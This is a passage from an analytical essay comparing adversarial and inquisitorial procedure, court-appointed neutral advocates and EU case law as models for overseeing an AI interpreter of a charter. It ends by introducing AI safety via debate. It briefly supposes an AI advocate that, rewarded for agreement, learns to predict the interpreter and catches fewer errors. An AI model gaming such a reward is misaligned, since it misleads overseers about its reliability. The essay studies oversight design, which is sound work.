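### Extreme witnesses and hostile questions

Economic models give the critics partial support. A small example shows why Kobayashi and Froeb found neither the adversarial court nor the neutral investigator better in general. Suppose five neighbours estimate how many nights a week the family slept on board, and their answers are 0, 6, 6, 6 and 7. The authority calls the neighbour who said 0, and the family calls the one who said 7. The one odd answer pulls a court that splits the difference down to 3.5, while an investigator who averages all five answers gets 5.

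If the estimates instead scatter evenly over some range around the truth, the two extremes lie near the ends of that range, and their midpoint is a very good guess. With ten such estimates, the midpoint's typical error is about a third smaller than that of the average. The parties may also know of more neighbours than the investigator does.

Frank and Frankel thought that honest witnesses suffer most during cross-examination. Langbein dismissed a famous tribute to it by the evidence scholar John Wigmore as "nothing more than an article of faith". In Fluet and Lanzi's model, cross-examination does harm unless the witness's own lawyer can ask further questions. In their numerical example, a court that could see all the evidence would decide correctly 85% of the time.

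| Procedure | Honest party fails questioning | Party hiding evidence fails | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | n/a | n/a | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination, then the party's own lawyer | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

With cross-examination alone, nearly half of the honest plaintiffs who rely on a single piece of evidence look like liars. The defendant's chance of finding the evidence falls from 50% to 31%, because the defendant can attack the plaintiff's case instead of searching. The plaintiff's chance falls from 86% to 79%.

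Allowing the plaintiff's lawyer to follow up recovers the lost accuracy, but the gain over no questioning is less than one percentage point. Fluet and Lanzi also try a version in which the available questions more easily make a witness look evasive. In that version, even the full procedure gets only 76.0% of cases right, slightly worse than no questioning.

One of their results supports Langbein's argument. A neutral examiner who could ask the same questions would do exactly as well as the two lawyers questioning in turn. Frankel doubted whether a judge without a file would know what to ask, but a German judge who has read the pleadings is better placed to know.

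### When both sides have the same evidence

The discussion so far concerns evidence that one side may have and the other may lack. *Adversarial decision-making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) covers cases in which everyone has seen all the evidence and the parties compete only over what it means. In a merger trial, for example, opposing economists build rival models to predict prices, and a tribunal that could not have built either model must decide which is more credible. A dispute over a charter is much closer to these cases than to the earlier ones.

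Suppose again that the interpreter must decide how many days' notice a "fair hearing" requires, and that the text, its history and earlier cases best support fourteen. The family wants more than fourteen days and the authority wants fewer. Each side proposes a reading, and the judge adopts one of the two. In the model, each interpretation has a likelihood, L, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if the interpretation were true. For a legal text, L can only be a looser measure of how well the materials support the reading.

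A perfect judge always picks the more likely of the two readings. If 14 days is the best-supported reading and the family proposes 28, the authority can win with 12, which is better supported than 28. The family would have done better with 15, but the authority could then answer with something closer to 14. Any proposal other than 14 can be beaten, so both parties propose 14. Each party cares only about winning, yet the judge ends up with the reading that a perfect neutral would have chosen.

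Real judges misjudge how well each reading is supported. In the model, random noise multiplies each likelihood before the judge compares them, and the plaintiff's interpretation then wins with probability

L_P^λ / (L_P^λ + L_D^λ),

where L_P and L_D are the likelihoods of the plaintiff's and the defendant's interpretations. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the judge's power to tell better from worse. The formula is easier to read as odds, which are L_P/L_D raised to the power λ. If the plaintiff's interpretation is twice as likely as its rival, the odds are 2^λ to 1:

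- At λ = 0 they are 1 to 1. The better interpretation wins 1/2 of the time, and the judge might as well toss a coin.
- At λ = 1 they are 2 to 1, and it wins 2/3 of the time.
- At λ = 3 they are 8 to 1, and it wins 8/9 of the time.

As λ grows without limit, the judge becomes perfect.

A noisy judge also changes what the parties argue, because a weaker reading has some chance of winning. Suppose the authority argues for 14 days' notice. The family can argue for 28 days, which is half as well supported, or for 56 days, which is a tenth as well supported. The table shows the family's chance of winning with each reading and the resulting average notice period.

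| λ | 28 days: chance of winning | Average notice | 56 days: chance of winning | Average notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 21.0 days | 1/2 | 35.0 days |
| 1 | 1/3 | 18.7 days | 1/11 | 17.8 days |
| 3 | 1/9 | 15.6 days | 1/1001 | 14.0 days |

At λ = 0 an extreme claim carries no penalty, so the family asks for 56 days. At λ = 1 it does better asking for 28. At λ = 3 asking for 56 days gains it almost nothing, and asking for 28 gains only a day and a half on average. So λ affects both how the judge chooses between the readings and how good those readings are. A good judge gives both sides a reason to offer readings closer to the best one, while a poor judge gives them a reason to move further from it.

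In the full model, the authority also shades its reading, but in the other direction. The two distortions partly cancel, though not completely when one side has more room to exaggerate. Froeb and colleagues give an example with λ = 1 and two pieces of evidence, 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best interpretation puts damages at 0.349. The defendant argues for 0.253 and the plaintiff for 0.507, which is further from the best answer. The plaintiff also claims that the evidence is not very informative, as the side hurt by evidence often does. The plaintiff wins 43% of the time, and the average award is 0.362.

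So the bias favours the more extreme side, but it is small in this example. The spread of the awards is more worrying for an AI interpreter. A judge who picks one side's model awards either 0.253 or 0.507, never 0.362, and neither award is close to 0.349. Such errors roughly average out over many separate damages claims, but a misreading of a charter recurs each time the charter is applied.

Froeb and colleagues find that more evidence solves the problem as well as a better judge does. If each new piece of evidence favours the better interpretation by 1.2 to 1, one piece hardly helps, but ten independent pieces together favour it by about 6 to 1. A judge with λ = 1 will then choose it 86% of the time. In a dispute about facts, the parties can often find another witness. But the charter has only one removal clause and one drafting history, and once the advocates have studied them, there may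 be little more to find. A dispute about meaning therefore depends more on the judge.

The model compares a noisy judge who hears advocates with a neutral interpreter who finds the best reading without error. Assuming no error favors the neutral interpreter, because the worry about an AI interpreter is that it doesn't find the best reading on its own.

### How much of the critique reaches disputes over meaning

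Frank, Frankel and Langbein all criticize argument about law less than the contest over facts. Frankel suggested putting truth above the client's interest only in "matters of fact". He also thought well of appellate advocacy, which mostly concerns law, and described it as a matter of scholarship, analysis and sound judgment, presented "with candor as well as artistry". Langbein's preferred system keeps lawyers to argue about the law. The best-known critics of adversarial procedure therefore offer little reason to keep opposed advocates out of a dispute about what "home" means.

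Facts are harder to separate from law than Langbein's division of labour suggests, because a judge's reading of the law determines which facts the judge looks for. The interpreter's reading led it to check only the register. Allen and colleagues' worry about prejudgment applies fully here. The family's lawyer would have to argue about the meaning of "home" before the interpreter chose what to investigate.

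The German duty to warn could help with this. It would require an interpreter to tell the family, before ruling, that its case lacked proof of a registered address. The family's lawyer would then know what test the interpreter was using and could challenge it. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator does part of this by showing the parties its list of key issues.

Frankel's case for a passive judge mostly doesn't apply to an AI interpreter in a dispute over meaning. Frankel called the American trial judge "a blind and blundering intruder" because the parties know the facts and the judge does not. The AI interpreter already has the materials, so if it raises a point of law that neither side has mentioned, it may be wrong, but not because it hasn't read the file.

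The complaint about shading applies fully to questions of meaning, and how serious it is depends on λ. In principle, an operator could estimate λ by giving the interpreter pairs of readings and counting how often it prefers the better one. If it chose correctly 80% of the time when one reading was twice as well supported, its odds would be 4 to 1, or 2², so λ would be 2. But there is no agreed way to measure whether one reading of a charter has twice the support of another. The test would be limited to pairs that experts agree about, which are probably the easy ones.

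The model also assumes that the judge's errors are random and favour neither side, but an interpreter that has applied the registered-address test for years is likely to favour it. Froeb and colleagues mention a version with λ = 1 in which the judge gives one interpretation more weight from the start, and the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. If the interpreter begins at 9 to 1 for the registered address and the family's reading is twice as well supported, the final odds are 9 to 2 against the family, which wins only 18% of the time. To have a better than even chance, the family's reading would have to be more than nine times as well supported as the authority's.

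## The view that the court must find the law for itself

A family that needs its reading to be nine times better supported than the authority's will probably lose if its lawyer argues badly, and has little hope if the lawyer never thinks of the reading. Many legal systems make the court responsible for correcting this, under the rule *iura novit curia*, Latin for "the court knows the law". The court may, and sometimes must, apply the correct law whatever the parties argue. American courts generally start from the opposite rule and decide only the questions the parties raise.

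*A Comparative Analysis of Content of Laws Inquiry* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2020) explains that the parties supply the facts and the court supplies the law. Under Croatia's Civil Procedure Act, for example, a court must hear a claim even if the plaintiff gives no legal basis for it. The court may disregard any basis the plaintiff does give, but it must stay within the bounds of the claim.

Suppose the houseboat family's lawyer argues only that the harbour authority should have let them register their mooring. An interpreter confined to that argument would examine only the registration rules. Under iura novit curia, it would also have to ask what "home" means, because the family has said that it lived on the boat, which is enough to raise the question.

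### What courts may raise, and where they stop

In German civil cases the judge works out which provisions govern the facts, and the parties need not cite any, but the Code of Civil Procedure forbids the court to award something nobody asked for. Before relying on a point that a party has evidently overlooked, the court must mention it and let the party comment. This requirement is part of the duty to warn, which Bohlander described. A judge who is convinced that a statute needed for the decision is unconstitutional must refer it to the Federal Constitutional Court, even if neither party has objected to the statute. The judge may not set the statute aside alone, so other judges examine that judge's reading of the constitution before it takes effect.

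The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has had to apply the rule with one side absent. In 1972 Iceland moved to extend its exclusive fishing zone to 50 nautical miles. Britain sued, and Iceland refused to take part. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (International Court of Justice, 1974), the court held that it had to consider "on its own initiative" every rule of international law that might be relevant, and that neither side had to prove what the law was. To add to what they already knew, the judges read the letters and documents that Iceland had sent and questioned Britain's lawyers.

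The court ruled that Iceland could not enforce the new limit against Britain, but that it had preferential rights in the waters and that the two countries must negotiate. The case is weak evidence that judges can find an absent side's best argument for themselves, because Britain had already offered in its pleadings to give Iceland a preferential position wherever conservation required limits on fishing.

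In the 1980s the United States withdrew from a case that Nicaragua had brought against it at the International Court of Justice over American military and paramilitary activities. In its 1986 judgment, the court explained why a party's absence hinders it less in deciding the law than in deciding the facts. It had to be as certain of the law as in any other case, and it could be, because it did not depend solely on the parties' arguments. It needed convincing evidence of the facts only "so far as the nature of the case permits", because its own inquiries could not fully make up for the missing party. The court still called the parties' views on the law "very material" and said its task was easier because the United States had argued some of the relevant points before withdrawing.

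The European Court of Human Rights may decide a complaint under an article of the Convention that the applicant never mentioned, but it may not rely on facts outside the complaint. It set out this rule in *Radomilja and Others v. Croatia* (2018), and the rule decided the case. The applicants claimed land that they and their predecessors had occupied for decades. Their claim relied on adverse possession, the rule that occupying land for long enough can make the occupier its owner. Croatian law did not count the years from 1941 to 1991, when such land was in "social ownership". The court had found in *Trgo v. Croatia* that refusing to count those years violated the right to property. But the applicants told the court that their case differed from *Trgo*, and relied on their occupation before 1941 and after 1991.

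In 2016 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights applied *Trgo* anyway and found for the applicants by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber, a larger panel that rehears some cases, reversed the decision. It reasoned that fifty more years of occupation were additional facts, not a new legal label for the old ones. Adding them created a new complaint, which the applicants had made too late. Without those years, they lost by fourteen votes to three. So even in a court that follows iura novit curia, the applicants' poor choice of argument lost them a ruling that the chamber had thought correct.

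A court that may raise points on its own initiative can also choose which side to help. In this case, the majority raised the time limit itself, although the government had not relied on it. Three of the judges objected that the majority had resolved every doubt against the applicants while supplying arguments the government had left out.

The same power lets a court narrow a case. *Jura Novit Curia and the European Court of Human Rights* (2022) argues that the judges should use the principle consistently and not to reduce their caseload. In one case, a Portuguese soldier was convicted after reporting the alleged misuse of public money. The soldier relied on four articles of the Convention, but the court examined only freedom of expression. That may have been the right category, but fitting an unusual complaint into a familiar category can also lead to premature closure.

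The Court of Justice of the European Union has decided when national courts must raise EU law that the parties missed. In *van Schijndel and van Veen v Stichting Pensioenfonds voor Fysiotherapeuten* (European Court of Justice, 1995), a dispute about compulsory membership of a pension fund, EU competition law was first raised in the Dutch supreme court. The European court held that national judges must apply binding EU rules unasked where national law allows them to. But EU law does not require judges to abandon a passive role by going beyond the dispute as the parties defined it and relying on different facts. The court reasoned that the parties should take the initiative in a civil case, that each side must be able to defend itself, and that new points cause delay. On the same day, it reached the opposite result in *Peterbroeck, Van Campenhout & Cie SCS v Belgian State*, partly because it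 seemed that no later court could have raised the EU point either.

This limit mattered to a group of Dutch farmers in *van der Weerd and Others* (European Court of Justice, 2007). During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, officials relied on a laboratory's test results to have animals slaughtered on farms near infected ones. An EU directive allowed only listed laboratories to do such tests, and the name listed for the Netherlands was not the name of the laboratory that did them. In related cases, other farmers argued that the laboratory was therefore unauthorised. According to the Dutch court, van der Weerd's group had not made this argument, though the farmers insisted that they had.

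The Dutch court thought the point could affect the outcome, but its procedural rules prevented it from raising the point. The European court held that EU law did not require the Dutch court to do so, because the farmers had had "a genuine opportunity" to raise it themselves. The European court has been more protective of consumers who face unfair contract terms.

### The right to answer the court's own point

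When a court finds its own law, a party might lose under a rule that nobody had mentioned, without a chance to explain why it does not apply. The usual remedy is for the court to announce the point and invite comments before it rules. A speaker at an arbitration event, quoted by SCC Times, called this invitation the critical "safety valve".

According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrators Applying the Law* (2022), French judges annulled the arbitration award in *Engel Austria GmbH v Don Trade* because the arbitrators had applied principles of Austrian law that the parties had neither raised nor debated. French courts accept that arbitrators may find the law for themselves, but they can annul even a legally correct award if it breaches the *principe du contradictoire*, the right of each party to comment on and contradict the case against it.

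Other countries give arbitrators more freedom. Swiss tribunals may go beyond the parties' arguments. Kluwer Arbitration Blog reports that Swedish courts treat the right to be heard as mainly a right to be heard on the facts, though parties must also be heard on law they could not reasonably have expected.

If the duty to consult the parties depends on surprise, it will miss the departures that have lasted longest. An interpreter would have to warn the family if it suddenly decided that a home must have a kitchen, but not if it applied a registered-address test it had already used in several hundred rulings, because any lawyer could have expected that. The German duty is more useful here because a party's oversight triggers it, whether or not the court's point is new. A simpler rule for an AI interpreter would be to announce the reading it proposes to apply in every case, even when that reading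 is an old one.

### An interpreter that has read everything

Iura novit curia assumes that the judge knows the law at least as well as the lawyers do. In practice, busy human judges often learn it from the lawyers. An AI interpreter comes much closer to what the rule assumes. It can read the charter, the whole drafting history and every earlier ruling before each case, then list the possible readings of "home" with the evidence for and against each. It can do this even when a family has no lawyer or the other side stays away, as Iceland did.

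A court that finds the law for itself would also treat like cases alike. Van der Weerd's group and the other farmers challenged similar decisions by the same official, but only the other farmers got an answer about the laboratory. A judge that checks the list of laboratories in every case would give both groups the same answer. This matters more for a founding text, because two parties should not be able to settle the meaning of "home" for everyone else by overlooking an argument.

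The interpreter would also be free to reject both sides' readings. In Froeb and colleagues' model, if the family argues for 28 days' notice and the authority for 7, the judge cannot choose 14, even if the text best supports it. A committee reviewing the award in *Caratube v. Kazakhstan* wrote that a tribunal faced with inept pleadings cannot settle for "the less implausible of the parties' arguments" (quoted in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Iura Novit Curia Stealing the Limelight Again*, 2016).

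The European court's reasons for a passive judge are also weaker here. An AI interpreter can list the possible readings on the day the case arrives and send the list to both parties, so new points cause little delay and each side can reply to them. Together, these are good reasons to have an AI interpreter search for readings itself, whatever else is done.

### When the interpreter's way of reading is the problem

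The rule helps only if the court knows the law. Suppose the interpreter searches for the meaning of "home" and finds several hundred rulings that all apply the registered-address test. It made those rulings itself, so if it takes them as overwhelming support for the test, it is treating its own mistake as authority.

The interpreter would probably still list the family's reading, since "the place where a person lives" is the first definition of a home in most dictionaries. Choosing between the readings is harder, and the interpreter would use the same judgment that led it to accept the registered-address test.

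The interpreter's past rulings also affect what the parties tell it. Lawyers who know that it decides by registration will send registration documents, and may never mention the nine years on board. If the interpreter then reconsidered the clause, it would lack the facts needed to apply the better reading. Under the approach in *Radomilja*, it could ask the family to clarify what they had already said, but it could not build a new case from facts they had never put forward.

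Human courts face the same danger, but they rarely leave a reading to one person. Fourteen judges sat in the *Fisheries* case and seventeen voted in *Radomilja*. Seventeen copies of one model would not be an equivalent panel, because they would tend to miss the same things. Repeating the search with one copy has the same weakness.

A natural reply is that, before the interpreter rules, a fresh copy of the model could write the best case that the draft ruling misreads the charter. The operator could give this copy the charter, the drafting history and the facts, but withhold the earlier rulings. This check takes little effort and is worth doing, and it would probably catch the houseboat error, because nothing in the removal clause suggests that a home has to be registered.

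It is less likely to work if the misreading comes from the model's training, which the fresh copy shares. The copy might raise objections that the interpreter can easily answer, such as the problem of the tent, and overlook the serious one. Even if the copy finds the serious objection, it still has to persuade the interpreter, and unlike the family's lawyer, it has no reason to appeal if it fails.

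An operator could test the method by planting misreadings in practice rulings, then counting how many the copy finds and how many the interpreter corrects. A good score would be encouraging, but people can only plant misreadings they already recognise.

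## The case for an appointed neutral advocate

A court that checks its own reading of the law brings to the check the same habits that shaped its ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union gives part of this job to an Advocate General, a member of the court who is not a judge and has no client. In cases that raise a new legal question, the Advocate General publishes an opinion on how the judges should decide before they deliberate. In the houseboat dispute, a similar official would listen to the family and the harbour authority, then give the interpreter a public opinion on what "home" means, even if it suited neither side.

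### How the office works

Article 252 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires Advocates General to act "with complete impartiality and independence" and to make reasoned submissions in open court. It provides for eight, but the member states' ministers can unanimously add more at the court's request, and there are now eleven. Ćapeta, who is one of them, explains in *The Advocates General at the General Court* (2025) that the member states appoint them by common accord after a committee has assessed each candidate. Five posts always go to the larger states, and the other states take turns filling the remaining six. Advocates General serve renewable six-year terms.

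A European Parliament briefing traces the office of Advocate General to France, whose highest administrative court hears an independent official before it rules. The French delegation pressed for a similar role at the European court in Luxembourg because it opposed letting judges publish dissents. An Advocate General's opinion serves some of the purposes of a dissent, but the judges receive it before they rule.

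Until 2003 every case got an Advocate General's opinion. Now only cases that raise a new point of law do, and by 2010 the share of cases with an opinion had fallen to about 60%, according to König and Eschenwecker in *The European Court of Justice and legal European integration*. In *Seventy Years of Advocates General at the Court of Justice*, Ćapeta (2023) describes how these cases are chosen. One judge first writes a preliminary report on whether the case raises anything new. An Advocate General reads the same file and may disagree, and by an unwritten rule the court does not refuse an opinion that the Advocate General thinks necessary. Ćapeta had not realised before joining the court how much this early step can determine what happens to a case.

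An AI interpreter would probably classify the houseboat case as a routine application of a settled test. A second reader with the right to insist that the case raises a new question could stop that mistake before anyone argues the merits.

If the case gets an opinion, the Advocate General takes part in any hearing, may question the lawyers, and then writes the opinion with a small team. The judges deliberate in secret, without the Advocate General, and may ignore the opinion. Ćapeta reports that Advocates General do not agree on what a good opinion contains. Some write something close to a draft judgment, while others set out several possible answers and argue for one. Setting out the alternatives is more useful against premature closure, because the judges then see the readings the Advocate General rejected.

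### Readings that neither side asked for

In the *UPA* case, an association of small Spanish farmers wanted to challenge an EU regulation on olive oil. Under long-standing case law, a private party could do so only if the measure affected it in a way that set it apart from everyone else, which a general rule almost never does. The farmers wanted an exception for when national courts offered no remedy. The EU institutions defended the existing test.

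In 2002 Advocate General Jacobs rejected both positions. The farmers' exception would have made the European court examine each country's procedural law. Under the existing test, the more people a measure harmed, the less likely it was that any of them could sue. Jacobs proposed letting a person sue whenever a measure had, or was liable to have, a substantial adverse effect on their interests.

The court refused, holding that only the member states could change the system, by amending the treaty. The member states later relaxed the rule for some kinds of measure, and Ćapeta credits Jacobs's opinion with the change. So his reading was useful even though the court rejected it. But the episode is also a warning, because if the judges were right that the treaty's words could not support that reading, the neutral advocate was the one proposing to depart from the treaty.

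With an Advocate General's help, the court went further in *Sturgeon v Condor* (2009). Passengers who had arrived about a day late claimed the compensation that an EU regulation grants for cancelled flights, arguing that such a long delay amounted to a cancellation. The airlines denied this. Advocate General Sharpston thought it hard to justify treating delayed passengers so differently from those whose flights were cancelled, and suggested that the court hear argument on whether the regulation was valid.

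The judges did not reopen the argument, but they based their ruling on the same comparison. They agreed with the airlines that a delay, however long, is not a cancellation, but held that passengers who arrive three or more hours late can claim the same compensation as passengers whose flights are cancelled.

An opinion from November 2026 may put the court in a similar position. The General Court, the EU's lower court, had annulled a €1.49 billion fine on Google over its advertising contracts with publishers. According to *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine* (Rijo, 2026), Advocate General Kokott thinks the General Court was wrong to demand a check of each contract, but that the fine must shrink. If the court follows her, Google would lose its annulment, and the European Commission would get back only part of its fine.

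Advocates General sometimes try out such an idea at the hearing. In a copyright case between the publisher Like Company and Google, lawyers had been treating an AI system's inputs and outputs as separate questions. TechnoLlama, a legal blog, reports that Advocate General Szpunar suggested looking at the whole chain of actions together. Google's counsel objected at once that copyright consists of several distinct rights, so Szpunar heard the main objection before writing his opinion.

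Ćapeta notes that the judges sometimes cite an opinion when they follow it but never mention it when they disagree. A colleague of hers suggested that a rejected opinion still creates obstacles that the judges' reasoning has to overcome. That may be so, but nobody outside the deliberations can check. An operator could require an AI interpreter to explain in its ruling whenever it rejects the neutral advocate's reading.

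### Influence or agreement

Researchers have tried for decades to work out how much these opinions matter. In *An Econometric Analysis of the Influence of the Advocate General*, Arrebola, Mauricio and Jiménez Portilla (2016) list earlier counts in which the court agreed with its Advocate General in 86%, 88% or 91% of the cases or issues examined. Their own study covers 285 cases from January 1994 to January 2014, excluding appeals from the General Court, in which an applicant asked the Court of Justice to annul an EU measure and an Advocate General gave an opinion. They chose annulment cases because these have few possible outcomes, which they reduced to two: annul at least part of the measure, or leave it standing.

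They then estimated how the chance of annulment changed with the Advocate General's advice, allowing for who sued, which Advocate General wrote the opinion, how many judges sat, the subject, and the type of measure. The court was about 67 percentage points more likely to annul when the Advocate General recommended it. The article's wording is "67 per cent more likely", but the figure is the gap between two probabilities. It could mean a rise from 12% to 79%, for example, but not from 12% to 20%.

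The estimate barely changed when Arrebola and colleagues added more factors, and they take this as a sign that they had not left out the real cause. But none of the factors measures the strength of the legal arguments for annulment. The closest is the number of judges, a rough sign of how clear the law was. The Advocate General and the judges may have read the same law and independently reached the same answer, and the researchers accept that their figure is not a perfect measure of causation.

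A made-up example shows how much agreement shared judgment alone could produce. Suppose one in three challenged measures is unlawful, and the Advocate General and the court each get the answer right 92% of the time, without any contact between them.

| Advocate General's advice | Chance that the measure is unlawful | Chance that the court annuls |
|---|---|---|
| Annul | 85% | 80% |
| Do not annul | 4% | 12% |

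The gap is 68 points, even though nobody in the example has persuaded anybody. The court in the example also annuls 36% of the measures, close to the 35% in the real sample. The figure of 67 is therefore compatible with the opinions having anything from no influence to a great deal.

Sanchez-Graells (2016) objected that the study counts cases thrown out on procedural grounds together with cases that failed on their merits. This is fair, since easy agreement about procedure would inflate the result. Sanchez-Graells also proposed using annulment cases without an opinion as a control group. That would help less, because the court skips the opinion when it thinks the law is settled, so the two groups differ in difficulty.

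König and Eschenwecker studied 3,931 legal issues that national courts had referred to Luxembourg between 1995 and 2011. They used an existing database that records whether each position favoured more European integration, protected national sovereignty, or did neither clearly. When the Advocate General and the European Commission both took the same clear side, their model predicts that the court would very probably take it too. When the two took opposite sides, as they did on 372 issues, the court leaned neither way. This doesn't show which of them the court preferred, because the Advocate General favoured integration on some of those issues and the Commission did on others. König and Eschenwecker make no strict causal claim, since the opinions weren't randomly assigned.

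Arrebola and colleagues describe an experiment that would show whether an advocate's opinion influences judges. Two panels would decide the same case after reading opposite opinions, or only one panel would read an opinion. They dismiss this as unfeasible because each panel would have to believe that it alone was deciding the case. The experiment is easy to run with an AI interpreter. An operator can give one fresh copy an opinion that a home is where people live, a second an opinion defending the register, and a third no opinion, then do the same with many other cases and count how often the ruling changes. The count would measure only influence. To find out whether the opinions improve the rulings, the operator would also need cases in which experts agree on the right reading.

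### The right to answer a neutral

An Advocate General gives an opinion after the parties have finished arguing. If the opinion contains a mistake, the party it hurts normally has no right to point it out before the judges rule.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, objected to a similar arrangement in *Vermeulen v. Belgium* (1996). Vermeulen was contesting a bankruptcy order before Belgium's highest civil court. An independent official of that court advised the judges on the appeal, Vermeulen had no chance to reply, and the official then sat in on the judges' deliberations. The Strasbourg court found a breach of the right to a fair hearing. It held that parties must be able to know and comment on any submission meant to influence the decision, even one from an independent official.

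Emesa Sugar, a company that exported sugar from Aruba, relied on this ruling in Luxembourg when it asked to submit written comments after an unfavourable opinion. The Court of Justice refused in *Emesa Sugar* (2000). It reasoned that an Advocate General belongs to the court, has the same status as a judge and represents no interest, so the opinion is part of the court's own work and not an outside submission. It also said that replies would cause delay, especially since the court would have to translate them. The court added that it could reopen the hearing if a case might be decided on an argument the parties had not debated.

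The following year the Strasbourg court examined the French original in *Kress v. France* (2001), a claim over medical treatment in a public hospital. It accepted that the French official spoke last, because lawyers could ask in advance for the general drift of the advice and could send the judges a short note after hearing it. If the official raised a new point, the presiding judge would adjourn so that the parties could address it. But the court ruled that the official's presence at the deliberations was a breach, because a litigant who had just heard the official argue against them might reasonably doubt that the official would stay neutral in private.

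France changed its rules so that a party can now keep the official out of the top administrative court's deliberations, and lawyers may speak briefly after the official has finished. The EU court in Luxembourg kept its system, in which Advocates General had never attended the deliberations. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg rejected a complaint from Dutch cockle fishers who had also wanted to answer an Advocate General's opinion. It presumed that EU procedure protects rights adequately, and thought the EU court's power to reopen a hearing was enough to sustain that presumption.

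That settled the legal dispute, but it does little to prevent misreadings, because the court that decides whether to reopen the hearing may already find the opinion convincing. The argument about delay is also weak for an AI interpreter, which can translate and read a reply within minutes. There is no good reason to deny the houseboat family and the harbour authority a few days to answer the neutral advocate.

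### Judges who act as Advocates General

Since October 2024 the General Court has answered some of the questions that national courts refer to Luxembourg. The transfer covers VAT, excise duties, the customs code, tariff classification, emissions trading and passengers' rights, so a case like *Sturgeon* would now normally go there. The General Court's judges elect two from among themselves to serve as Advocates General, along with substitutes, for a three-year term that is renewable once. Each gives opinions only in cases before a chamber they do not belong to, and neither sits as a judge in any referred case.

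*The transfer to the General Court of part of the jurisdiction* (Stancu, 2026) reports that national courts sent 123 requests in these areas between November 2024 and April 2026. The Court of Justice sent 101 of them on to the General Court, which had decided 17 by April, five of them after an opinion from an Advocate General. One of these five, *Credidam*, concerned a business that had broadcast music without a licence and owed triple the usual fee. The judges fully adopted the Advocate General's solution, under which VAT is due on the tripled amount. The body that collects the fees had asked for VAT and the business had denied owing any, so the Advocate General agreed with one of the parties on that question.

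The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) called the first full year's results "most satisfying". Its average case took 16.7 months in 2025, down from 17.7 the year before, according to its *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). One year's fall is weak evidence about the reform's effect, and it doesn't show whether the rulings are better.

Ćapeta thinks the rules for the General Court's new Advocates General may give them a reason not to look for questions of principle, such as how to interpret the EU treaties. The General Court is not allowed to decide such questions, so an Advocate General who discovers one in a case must recommend sending the case back and cannot propose an answer. A neutral advocate for an AI interpreter would have the same reason not to look if they had to give up every case in which the meaning of the charter turned out to be in doubt.

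The First Advocate General, whom the other Advocates General elect, can also challenge one of these rulings after the General Court has given it. If he or she sees a serious risk to the unity or consistency of EU law, he or she has one month to propose that the Court of Justice review the decision. This has already happened with a February 2026 ruling, in which the General Court allowed a Polish gas and electricity clearing house to deduct VAT for the period in which it made its purchases, although the invoices arrived in the next one. The invoices arrived before the deadline for the tax return, according to Bloomberg Tax's *European General Court Issues Preliminary Ruling on Polish Input VAT Deduction Rules* (2026).

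This seemed to contradict established case law, as Shumakova points out in *CJEU Review of the Judgment on VAT Deduction Periods*. The First Advocate General proposed a review, the Court of Justice agreed to it in March, and the ruling has no effect until the review ends. PwC (2026) reports that an opinion of 10 September proposes restoring the old rule, under which a business deducts the tax in the first period in which it has both the purchase and the invoice.

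An official whose job is to challenge an AI interpreter's rulings would spare the losing side from having to find the money or energy to do it. But the official looks for rulings that break with earlier ones. The houseboat ruling agrees with several hundred earlier rulings, so a check for consistency would not catch it. To be useful, the official would have to compare each ruling with the charter itself.

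### An AI as the neutral advocate

For a human official, independence mostly means that nobody can give them orders or punish them for an unwelcome opinion. Even the Advocates General are not fully independent, because their opinions carry their names and governments decide whether to reappoint them. Carrubba and Gabel, cited by Arrebola and colleagues, found that governments can sometimes influence the Advocates General they nominated. In 2020 the member states replaced Sharpston, the British Advocate General, before her six-year term had ended. Kochenov and Butler call this a dismissal "under the pretext of Brexit" and accuse the court of helping.

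An AI advocate has no career to protect, but its operator can retrain it or rewrite its instructions between cases, and outsiders may never notice. The closest equivalent to a fixed term would be to freeze the model and its published instructions for a set period. A body that does not run the interpreter should control any change.

The advocate would also need to read the charter independently of the interpreter. A model from the same developer may share the interpreter's way of reading, even if it takes no orders. Choosing a model from a different developer, trained on different data, would help, though most large models learn from much the same text. The operator should keep the interpreter's rulings out of the advocate's training and have the advocate commit to a reading of the charter before it sees earlier cases.

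If developers reward the advocate for how often the interpreter adopts its opinions, it will learn to predict the interpreter. Its record would then appear to improve while it caught fewer departures. An agreement rate of 90% would be no more informative than it is for the Advocates General at the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

Even a fully independent neutral needs a theory of the case, and can settle on a familiar one as early as Fuller and Randall's judge did. An advocate for the family can't do that, because the familiar theory loses the family's case. A neutral who finds the registered-address test convincing will recommend it, whereas a devil's advocate would have to attack it anyway. Dewatripont and Tirole's point about pay applies less, because a salaried neutral earns the same whatever the court decides. But such a neutral also loses nothing by stopping after the first good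 argument or letting a bad ruling stand.

Requiring the neutral advocate to write out the best case for each serious reading before choosing one would recover part of this. Some Advocates General already work roughly this way.

At the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg the loss is small, because the Advocate General is an addition to the parties, not a replacement for them. Both sides have already argued, and in nearly every referred case the Commission has too. The Advocate General can then propose what neither side will, such as a notice period between the ones the two parties want. Without the parties, the neutral advocate would be a single expert whose mistakes nobody has a reason to challenge.

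It also matters whether the parties can reply after the neutral advocate speaks. Suppose the advocate advises that a boat is a home once somebody has lived on it for a year. The family has lived on board for nine years, so it will accept that test. The harbour authority, if it can still reply, has good reason to ask where the charter mentions a year.

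## The proposal that AI systems argue before a judge

The harbour authority doesn't need the neutral advocate's expertise to ask where the charter mentions a year, and anyone can check the answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way of supervising AI systems that relies on this kind of flaw being easier to find than the argument is to build. Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge their answers, which stops working once the answers are too complicated for people to judge. Under the proposal, called debate, a second AI system argues with the first.

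### Why a lie should lose

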